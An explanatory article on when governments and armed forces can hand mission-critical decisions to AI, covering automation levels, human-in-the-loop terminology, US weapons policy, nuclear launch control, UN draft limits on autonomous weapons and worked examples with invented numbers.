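# Trusting AI with mission-critical decisions in defence and government: decision limits and human oversight

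## What it means to give a machine a decision

Armed forces and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, find targets, guide weapons and screen claims for public money. Most mistakes in this work do little more than waste time, but some kill people, widen a war or cut off a household's income. A decision is mission-critical if getting it wrong would defeat the mission or cause grave harm that is hard to undo. A warship's crew faces such a decision when radar shows something closing fast on the ship. If they hold fire and it is a missile, they may lose the ship, and if they fire and it is an airliner, they kill everyone aboard. A benefits office faces one when it considers stopping a family's payments, because even if an appeal restores the money months later, the family may already have lost its home.

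When people say that a machine "decides", they mean that software computes an output and an organisation has arranged for something to happen as a result. The organisation delegates the decision when it lets the output take effect without a person deciding that particular case. If the software only informs, ranks or recommends, and a person still formally decides, the arrangement is usually called decision support. The distinction between delegation and decision support is less clear than the names suggest.

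### The four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which system functions to automate, and how far. It divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A machine can do nearly all of one stage and none of another.

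They also listed ten levels of automation, but a five-level scale from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, is enough for most purposes. At the first level, the person does everything. At the second, the system makes suggestions, and the person decides and acts. At the third, the system decides and acts with the person's agreement. At the fourth, it decides and acts unless the person vetoes it. At the fifth, it does everything alone.

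The Altius, a drone from the US defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole attack by itself. But an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which draws on a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The drone's level of automation is therefore high for gathering information, analysing it and flying the attack, but low for deciding whether to attack. People chose to limit the drone in this way, and both the system's design and its standard operating procedure maintain that limit.

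The operator's choice also depends on accurate information from the earlier stages. If the recognition software marks a fuel truck as a missile launcher, an operator who approves the strike chooses freely but is mistaken about the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion sorts systems by a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop watches and can stop the system. If people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once someone has activated the system.

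American policy on weapons uses other words. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. The think tank CSIS, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the two vocabularies roughly like this:

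| Common phrase | US category | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; with some missiles, nothing |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The system | Intervene and end the attack |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The system | Nothing |

The department treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, because a stop button does not change who picked the target.

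The match is loosest for semi-autonomous weapons, which can involve much less human control than a person approving each action. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further help. Some lock on only in flight, and the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, observes that a semi-autonomous weapon can be largely unsupervised and can even choose when and how to attack, provided a person chose the target.

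An operator may also select a group. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a particular model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software is doing much of the selecting. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

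### When advice decides

A system that only recommends sits low on MITRE's ladder. Whether it stays there depends on the person's chance to disagree.

Suppose a system sends an intelligence officer 120 recommended targets in a twelve-hour shift, or one every six minutes. If a proper check against independent sources takes an hour, the officer can check only twelve. The officer will approve or reject the other 108 on some other basis, such as the system's own score, a glance at an image or a habit of saying yes. The officer formally decides all 120 cases, but in most of them is agreeing to a decision the software has in practice already made. These numbers are invented, but any office where recommendations arrive faster than people can check them has the same problem.

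Giving a human reviewer more time would not always help. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in a UK government concept note of May 2024 on military decision-making, write that operational data arrives too fast and in too great a quantity for people to make informed decisions. They want machine help for this reason, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a person can check that help. They add that an overseer needs to understand how the machine reached its output, and that even the scientists who build some of these models find the process hard to interpret. A reviewer who has only the system's own summary as evidence has little basis for disagreeing with it.

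*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists two psychological worries from earlier research. One is framing, where the way a system presents a choice changes which option people take. The other is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice, or do nothing when it is silent, despite available evidence to the contrary. The article surveys these effects without measuring them, so it does not show how large they are among military staff.

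Civil rules have the same problem. *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, from the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI output to make an arrest or deny a government benefit, although its chief AI officer can now waive the bar. "Solely" is a weak test because a clerk's signature may be enough to meet it. Elsewhere, the same policy uses a better test, requiring human oversight where the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. That test depends on how much weight the output carried, regardless of who signed. But the policy does not count support work such as translation as relying solely on AI, even though a mistranslated answer can cause a claim to fail before any official reads it.

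### Rules, trained models and language models

How much anyone can check depends on the software. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and that people should say which type they mean. Three types matter most for people who write limits or design tests.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that people wrote. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes automated equipment as running on rules that allow no deviation. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships against incoming missiles, is a lethal example. Engineers developed it in the 1970s, and as Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, it uses no AI. Operators set minimum and maximum values for criteria such as speed and angle of approach, and someone switches the system on. It then searches for, tracks and fires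 at whatever fits the profile, including friendly targets. An engineer can read such a rule and test it with values just inside and just outside the limits, but cannot as easily foresee every object that will satisfy the rule and should not.

A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "tank" and "no tank". Developers typically show it many labelled examples, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Because nobody writes the resulting rule or can simply read it from the model, testers measure how often the model errs on a sample of images. Their result holds for conditions that resemble the sample. Schraagen notes that a change as small as a slightly different camera angle can cause problems. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, and Walker and Smeddle describe altered inputs that could lead a model to label a weapon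 as a harmless object. Limits on a classifier have to be set outside the model. Its owners can restrict the places and weather in which they use it, or require it to pass a case to a person when its confidence score is low.

Large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text, produce text such as briefings, summaries and proposed plans. This makes them harder to test than classifiers. A classifier has only a few possible answers, so a tester can count the wrong ones. An essay on what an enemy commander intends has no fixed set of possible answers, and it may be mostly right but wrong on the point that matters. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false, and Walker and Smeddle cite a theoretical argument that developers can never remove this entirely. The sensible limits for a language model concern what it may read, which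 other systems it may operate, and who checks its claims against the sources before anyone acts.

Real products mix the types. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, uses trained vision models to find vehicles and structures in images, sends alerts when conditions set by its users are met, and answers questions typed in plain English. Wood and colleagues take this description from Palantir's own claims. If it is accurate, a single test score for the whole platform would mean very little.

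### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is what a person believes or feels about a system. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person believes about it. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job under given conditions. People use "trust" for all three, which causes confusion because each can change while the others stay the same.

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people connected with a defence organisation, including pilots, engineers and trainers. One participant, an analyst who studies how people work with autonomous systems, distinguished trust from trustworthiness. "Trust is what a person feels about a person or system", she said, and you can say that you distrust a system while admitting that it is trustworthy. A former Air Force engineer said, "I trust something because I'm told to." This is closer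 to reliance, because a soldier under orders uses the equipment and his private opinion of it may not matter.

The researchers also found that junior people, mostly in land forces, tended to trust without question, while pilots wanted to keep control themselves. Ten interviews in one organisation are not enough to show that armies and air forces differ in general, but they do show that when a commander asks "do the troops trust it?", people may interpret the question differently.

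People under-use a sound system when they distrust it, and high trust can lead them to rely on a system where they should not. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A system that is trustworthy in one situation may not be in another. Schraagen gives the example of a self-driving car, which may cope in sunny California but fail in a harsh winter. Engineers call the conditions for which they have tested and authorised a system its operating envelope, and a claim that a system is trustworthy means little until someone specifies those conditions.

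### Bounded autonomy

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people cannot reason about the world in its full complexity, so they build a simplified model of it and behave rationally within that model. He called this bounded rationality. Jan Maarten Schraagen, a Dutch human-factors researcher, applies the idea to machines.

Schraagen starts from three requirements for full autonomy, taken from a 2018 framework by Kaber. An agent would need viability, meaning it can keep functioning in its environment; independence from the help of others; and self-governance, the freedom to define its own goals and work out how to reach them. In Schraagen's view, no current weapon has all three, and no responsible commander would accept one that did, because nobody could predict what it would do. Existing weapons have bounded autonomy, meaning they can operate alone as long as their surroundings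 stay close to the simplified model they depend on.

Schraagen then divides autonomy into two kinds. Platform autonomy is what the weapon does by itself after activation, such as selecting and attacking a target. Mission autonomy is a confusing name, because it refers to people setting the task and its constraints (the target parameters, the orders and the law). These constraints limit what the weapon does by itself. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies a search pattern and dives onto any radar that meets its criteria, without supervision. Many people class it as fully autonomous, but Schraagen thinks it differs only in degree from an ordinary guided missile, because people wrote the criteria for both.

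The philosopher Linda Eggert objects, in the same book, that programming a weapon does not put it under human control later. People may specify "enemy combatants" in the morning, but the machine picks out a particular man in the afternoon, perhaps for reasons no one can explain. Schraagen replies that a weapon that surprised its users in this way would not have been tested properly, and that commanders would refuse it. His whole position then depends on the tests, yet earlier in the chapter he argues that peacetime tests are a poor guide to war. Eggert's objection seems weak against a Phalanx shooting at missiles over open sea, where a few numbers describe the target well, but it is much stronger against a trained classifier looking for people in a town.

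People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what to hand over. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Some attacks also arrive too fast for a person to respond. Others hold that a person must decide. Around 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the United States to work for a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons. Schraagen, following the engineer Missy Cummings, would build control into the design. Both think an operator who is short of time and swamped with information is a poor safeguard, and Cummings would allow a weapon to be used against moving targets only after rigorous tests had shown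 that it does better than people would. Good test results would strengthen the case for speed and accuracy and the case for control by design, but they would do little to persuade someone whose reason for wanting a ban is that nobody could be held accountable for a wrongful death.

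## Which decisions can be handed over

Software can balance the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds and stop one failure from setting off the next. No engineer can react that fast, so few people mind that engineers don't approve each adjustment. But most people would want a person to choose which district gets its power back first after a storm. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make roughly this distinction for civil infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They would let machines act alone where people are physically too slow, provided engineers have built in safety limits and a fallback. They would require a person's approval before any step that could cause major harm, and in a crisis they would have people set the goals and limits. They base their argument on technical standards and earlier research, without a trial of their own. They do not discuss weapons, but much of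 their reasoning applies to weapons too.

### Five criteria

Lack of time is the usual reason for delegating a decision to AI. The case for doing so depends on whether a person has enough time to form a view after the system detects something. A sailor may have seconds to judge an incoming missile. An official considering whether to stop a benefit has days, and taking them costs the office a few more payments at most.

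Whether a decision can be handed over depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An organisation can sometimes reduce the harm by delegating only one of the possible answers. A benefits office, for example, could let software approve claims but have a person decide every refusal. The software might then lose the office money by approving claims it shouldn't, but it couldn't make a family lose its home by wrongly refusing one.

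A machine also needs a predictable setting. Sharma and Pursiainen note that a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically when it has no adequate rules for the conditions it meets. Such conditions are common in war because the enemy creates them on purpose. Developers also have little wartime data to train a system on. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, point out that civilian systems learn constantly from real cases, while armed forces meet their adversaries only occasionally.

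Someone must also be able to state the right answer in advance. For a gun like the Phalanx, a few numbers are enough. But the law of armed conflict forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for "excessive". Engineers can now build weapons designed to avoid civilians, but experts cited by the US broadcaster ABC 17 News think armed forces should never hand over the judgement of how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

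Finally, a decision can be handed over only if errors show while there is still time to correct them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop fails if warning signs lag behind events or the intervention comes at the wrong moment. A bad adjustment on a grid shows in the readings almost at once, but a claimant may need months to overturn a wrong refusal, and a missile strike on an airliner cannot be undone.

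Here is a rough application of the criteria to four decisions:

| | Balancing a grid | Last-ditch missile defence at sea | Stopping a benefit | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Milliseconds | Seconds | Days | Minutes |
| Harm from an error | Usually small, but can spread | Hundreds of lives | A household's income, perhaps its home | Millions of lives |
| Setting | Stable and well measured | Fairly simple over open sea, unless an enemy uses decoys | As varied as people's lives | No precedent |
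| Can someone state the right answer in advance? | Yes | Mostly | In part | No |
| Do errors show in time? | Yes | Rarely | Often not | No |

Errors in missile defence can do great harm and are hard to catch, but navies delegate the decision because crews have so little time to respond. Defending that choice means giving the shortage of time more weight than the other two criteria.

### A simple test, with invented numbers

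Delegate the decision when:

(machine error rate − human error rate) × loss from an error < expected loss from waiting for a human

The left side is the extra harm from using the machine, averaged over many cases. The human error rate is for a person who answers in time, and the right side includes the harm from answering too late. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that in wartime a warship's radar picks up an object closing fast, and it is equally likely to be a missile or an airliner. Shooting down an airliner or letting a missile through would kill 200 people. The machine gets 2% of such cases wrong and an officer gets 0.5% wrong, so the machine's extra errors would kill an average of (0.02 − 0.005) × 200 = 3 people per encounter. But an officer who has to approve each shot answers too late 30% of the time, and if the object is a missile, the ship then sinks. Waiting for approval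 would therefore kill an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × 200 = 30 people per encounter, so the navy should delegate the decision to the machine.

Suppose the same ship is near a civilian airport in peacetime, where only one fast-closing object in 1,000 is a missile. If the error rates stay the same, waiting for the officer would lose 0.001 × 0.3 × 200 = 0.06 lives on average, compared with 3 if the machine decides, so the officer should decide. Because the same gun can be suitable in one situation and not in another, a navy cannot approve it once and for all, and also has to decide when a crew may switch it on.

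Suppose that retaliating against a false nuclear alarm would kill 100 million people, and that a machine would do so after one alarm in 10,000 and a national leader after one in 100,000. Letting the machine decide would then kill an average of 0.00009 × 100 million = 9,000 more people per alarm. Waiting for the leader could also lose lives, because a faster launch could destroy enemy missiles still in their silos, though it would not stop those already in the air. If one alarm in 10,000 is real and a faster launch would then save a million people, waiting would lose an average of 0.0001 × 1 million = 100 lives per alarm. This is far below 9,000, so the leader should decide.

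### Where the test breaks down

The nuclear result is less secure than it looks. If the machine launched by mistake no more often than the leader, the left side would be zero, and the test would favour handing over the launch decision. With these numbers, the test favours handing it over even if the machine's error rate is slightly higher, as long as it is within one in a million of the leader's. Nobody could measure so small a difference without millions of realistic nuclear alarms to test on, which don't exist.

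Even at sea, the answer depends on the machine's error rate, which the navy may not know. If an enemy's decoys raised that rate from 2% to 20% and did not fool the officer, the machine's extra errors would cause 39 deaths, more than the 30 caused by waiting. The navy might learn of the higher error rate only after the decoys had worked.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether many copies of one program will make the same mistake together. If 100 ships meet the same decoy and each has a 1% chance of firing on it by mistake, the expected number of mistaken shots is one, whether officers or software make the decision. If 100 officers judge independently, the chance of ten or more mistaken shots is below one in ten million. If every ship runs the same software on the same signals, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fire. A test that measures only the average would give the same result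 for both fleets, but the difference would matter to a commander because a hundred mistaken shots are more likely to start a war than one. The real gap would be smaller than this, since officers who trained at the same school don't judge fully independently either.

Different programs can also trigger one another. Balis and O'Neill recall the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when an automated trading algorithm started a spiral that took nearly 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index of US shares in 20 minutes. Share prices recovered most of the loss that day, but if two automated forces fired on each other, nobody could undo the deaths.

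The test also assumes that whoever makes fewer serious mistakes should decide, a problem that better numbers would not fix. Societies do not always assign decisions that way. For example, a retired judge is not allowed to pass sentence, even with a better record than the sitting judge.

### The argument from speed

In April 2026 the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what its forces fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so its public description comes from Bloomberg News reporters who reviewed it. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a person initiate each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries'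 progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

The drafters also warn that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document does not contain. They caution against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. In an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting, they write that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders are responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the drafters were describing a possible future.

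Speed is a good argument for delegating a decision when seconds decide the outcome. Balis and O'Neill say governments have already delegated for this reason in missile defence and cyber defence. For missile defence, they judge that responding late, or not at all, will in most cases be riskier than an occasional accident, which applies the test above. US Patriot air-defence missiles, for example, have shot down friendly aircraft. After one such case, the military put people back into part of the process, but the system still shot down another.

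Balis and O'Neill argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough to deal with military AI. Software is spreading through planning, intelligence and command, so by the time a person approves a strike, algorithms have already selected much of what that person sees. They write that calling this "decision support" creates a "reassuring illusion". They doubt that more oversight of the technology would prevent misuse, and note that people often step in when the machine was better placed to decide. They would rather change the armed forces by redesigning headquarters and training commanders to both use the software and challenge it.

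Balis and O'Neill are right that a human's approval can be a formality, as it would be for an officer with 120 targets to approve in a shift. But that officer's superiors could send fewer targets or assign more people to check them. The two examples of successful delegation are also narrow, since Balis and O'Neill explain that missile defences work within a limited design space and after rigorous testing. Their paper largely leaves aside ethics and law, and it builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, which sells technology to armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence has kept the phrase they criticise, "meaningful human control". Its policy framework, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, calls for such control through human involvement that suits the context.

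Armed forces also create some of the time pressure themselves. Balis and O'Neill observe that once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same. In the terms of the test, each side's delegation raises the other's loss from waiting. Both may be right to delegate, given what the other has done, but both end up with less time to notice a mistake. Plenty of targeting is not urgent, though. If planners mean to strike a building that will still be there tomorrow, they can usually spend an extra hour checking with little loss, however fast the rest of the war is moving.

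### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some people would refuse to let a machine decide to kill even if it never hit the wrong person. Under what many call the dignity objection, a weapon that matches a person to a target profile treats him as an object to sort, even when the match is correct. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine, because taking a life justly requires a human to weigh the reasons for and against it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", Bloomberg reports.

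Objections about reliability are different, because better engineering could answer them. Anthropic, a US company that supplies AI to the Pentagon, fell out with it in part by insisting that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The "yet" leaves room for a change of mind that Asaro's argument does not allow. (Anthropic also held that humans should make the final decision to use force.)

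The main reply to the dignity objection is that more accurate weapons save lives. If autonomous weapons killed five civilians where human crews would have killed ten, a ban would lead to five more deaths, and it would be hard to justify the ban to those five people by appealing to their dignity. Artillery crews also rarely see the people they kill, so their victims get little individual consideration either. A defender of the objection can answer that the crew could have refused to fire, and that some prohibitions hold even when breaking them would save lives, as many people believe about torture. More accurate weapons would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the way someone reaches a decision to kill can itself wrong the victim, or whether only the result matters.

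In practice the two sides clash less often than this suggests. The objection hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun does not target people. And an armed force can often get the accuracy of AI without handing over the decision. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope more AI will help fix targeting mistakes. Software could, for example, compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for the person who makes the decision. The two sides do conflict when a weapon has lost contact with its operator, or has to act against people too quickly for anyone to review the attack.

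### Nuclear launch

Governments come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

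The standard example in this debate is the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report a confirmed strike. He refused, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* credits him with preventing a retaliatory strike, but nobody can know that, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov did tell the BBC thirty years later that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

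Petrov used his knowledge of what a real attack would probably look like, which the warning system lacked. Engineers could have programmed the system to disregard a launch of only five missiles, but they would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have exploited it. Another officer might have followed protocol, so the case does not prove that people are reliable. Petrov himself said, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." A person overseeing such a system is a safeguard only if he has independent grounds for doubting it and is willing to act on them.

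In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political statement that bound neither country. Congress put a similar idea into the US defence act for 2025. The provision, archived by ETO AGORA, is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. Under it, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

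The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A committee draft is not law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the same draft would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the committee was also preparing for more autonomy outside nuclear weapons.

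International progress on human control of nuclear weapons has been slight. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution of December 2025 calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command. It also describes talks on the subject between the three largest nuclear powers before their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Pravda.Ru is a Russian outlet, and its claims need caution. At the summit, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Two accounts of the declaration, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, mention no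 commitment on AI.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The traditional reasoning behind automatic retaliation is that an attacker cannot hope that a frightened leader will hold back. If this does prevent wars, then waiting for a human decision would allow some wars that automation would have deterred, though nobody knows how many. But with automatic retaliation, nobody could question a false alarm like the one the Soviet system produced in 1983.

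The promises of human control also cover only the last step. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects advances in AI to change how information is processed, verified and presented. Better verification might have caught the sunlight on the clouds. But if the same software both raises the alarm and confirms it, a president with minutes to decide may have no independent evidence to check either against. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already being integrated without the safeguards to manage it, and urges every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such failures.

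## Writing the limits: targets, place, time, number and what to do in doubt

A navy that lets a gun fire by itself still has to decide what the gun may fire at, where, for how long and how often. It does this with a bounded decision rule, which sets in advance what a system may do, under which conditions, and what happens when those conditions are not met. Whoever writes the rule is making many life-and-death decisions at once, usually without knowing the details of any of them.

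### Nine limits and the harm each prevents

The examples in this table are for an imaginary armed drone.

| Limit | Example | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks and mobile radars only | Attacks on buses or ambulances that fit a looser description |
| Area | A box of 5 km by 2 km | Strikes across a border, or where nobody has checked for civilians |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Strikes based on out-of-date information |
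| Number of engagements | Two | One mistake repeated many times |
| Environment | Daylight, no fog | Use in conditions that testers never tried |
| Required confidence | A score of at least 0.9 | Attacks on weak evidence |
| When to refer a case to a person | A score between 0.5 and 0.9 | Software settling doubtful cases alone |
| When to stop | A recall order or a failed sensor | Attacks that go on after a ceasefire or a fault |
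| Default when no answer comes | Hold fire | A person's silence counting as approval |

Some of these limits work only if they cover more than one machine. If a hundred ships run the same program and all mistake the same decoy for a target, a cap of two engagements per ship still allows two hundred mistaken engagements. To limit that risk, a commander needs a cap for the whole fleet and some way for the ships to keep a shared count.

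The confidence limit is easy to misread because a score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if testers have checked the software's scores against similar cases.

The default matters most when the other limits don't settle a case, and the safe default isn't always obvious. A benefits office can decide that a payment continues if no caseworker answers within ten days, which costs little, but a ship's crew whose default is to hold fire may lose the ship.

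### Where the limits appear

US Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical limits. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the directive requires tests to ensure that weapons "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other constraints, consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing, so the default appears to be stopping if the operator doesn't answer. But this requirement applies only when a weapon cannot keep within the limits its commander intended, so it would not stop a weapon from firing if the commander's rules treat silence as permission. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities.

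In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further, recommending bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them, for example by restricting them to situations where no civilians are present.

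A UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted a similar list under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft that delegates took to Geneva in March 2026, would have states limit a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, area and number of engagements. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, even by learning during the mission. Another clause would keep such weapons inside a defined perimeter and restrict them to military objects.

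The July 2026 draft kept most of this. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, lists the same restrictions on target type, time, space and number, and a requirement that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. But the draft no longer included the restriction to military targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for that restriction to be restored in a form that covers only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

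The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft again on 3 September. He now used the term "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" does not seem much clearer. If a drone widens its search by 200 metres to fly round a storm, two armies could easily disagree about whether that is a material change.

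Before the group adopted its report, the chair also explained what it meant by a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he distinguished, much as the US directive does, between a formation that the planners have picked out and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class still counts as autonomous. This partly answers the puzzle of the tanks that scatter before a drone swarm arrives. The drones are choosing from a class if they attack any tank they find, but not if they can recognise the original tanks and attack only those.

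At the same session, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the text to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. On that reading, it matters a great deal how broad the parameters are. For example, a commander who authorises attacks on any military vehicle within 200 kilometres will rarely need to change anything.

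The group adopted the report, which is not a treaty, by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told governments at a later preparatory meeting that the report requires human control and judgement and specifies how people exercise them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript).

Neither the directive's clause nor the December draft mentions a required level of confidence. The draft also doesn't cover what a weapon should do when it refers a case to a person and nobody answers.

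### An invented example: a gun that guards a base

This example and all its numbers are invented. A gun protects a military base, which has a field hospital, against drones. Radar tracks each approaching object, and a trained classifier uses camera images to score how likely the object is to be a drone. The commander writes six rules:

1. Consider only objects within 1,500 metres, below 300 metres in height and heading for the base.
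2. Of these, consider only objects that move at 20 to 80 metres per second and send no friendly signal from a transponder, a radio that identifies an aircraft automatically.
3. If the score is 0.9 or more, fire. If it is between 0.5 and 0.9, alert the operator, who can approve or forbid the shot. If it is lower, hold fire.
4. If the operator has not answered by the time the object is 500 metres away, fire.
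5. After three engagements or two hours, stop until the commander renews the authorisation.
6. Stop at once if the radar fails or the operator presses the stop button.

Three objects then approach the base at different times.

| | Hostile drone | Medical helicopter with a failed transponder | Flock of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (metres per second) | 50 | 60 | 14 |
| Height (metres) | 120 | 100 | 80 |
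| Friendly signal | None | None | None |
| Classifier score | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Result | Gun fires at 1,500 metres | Gun alerts the operator, then fires at 500 metres | Gun holds fire |
| Correct? | Yes | No | Yes |

The classifier cannot identify the birds with confidence, but they are too slow for rule 2. The same rule would let in a small hostile drone flying at 12 metres per second, so the commander has accepted a gap in the defence to guard against false alarms.

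The helicopter is flying straight towards the camera in heavy rain, so the camera shows only a small dark shape. The operator gets the alert when the helicopter is 1,500 metres away. At 60 metres per second, it covers the next 1,000 metres in about 17 seconds, which the operator spends trying to radio the pilot. This is sensible, but it doesn't count as an answer to the alert, so the gun shoots the helicopter down. The fault is in rule 4, since the radar, the classifier and the gun all worked as designed.

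### What a repair costs

The simplest repair is to reverse rule 4, so that the gun holds fire when no answer comes. Suppose 200 hostile drones approach in a year, 30 of them get a doubtful score, and the operator answers too late in one case in five. Under the new rule, the gun lets through 6 drones that it would otherwise have shot down. If each kills half a person on average, the change causes 3 more deaths a year. Suppose also that 5 friendly aircraft a year arrive with failed transponders and doubtful scores. Under the old rule, the gun shoots down one of them. If that aircraft has four people aboard, the change saves 4 lives a year.

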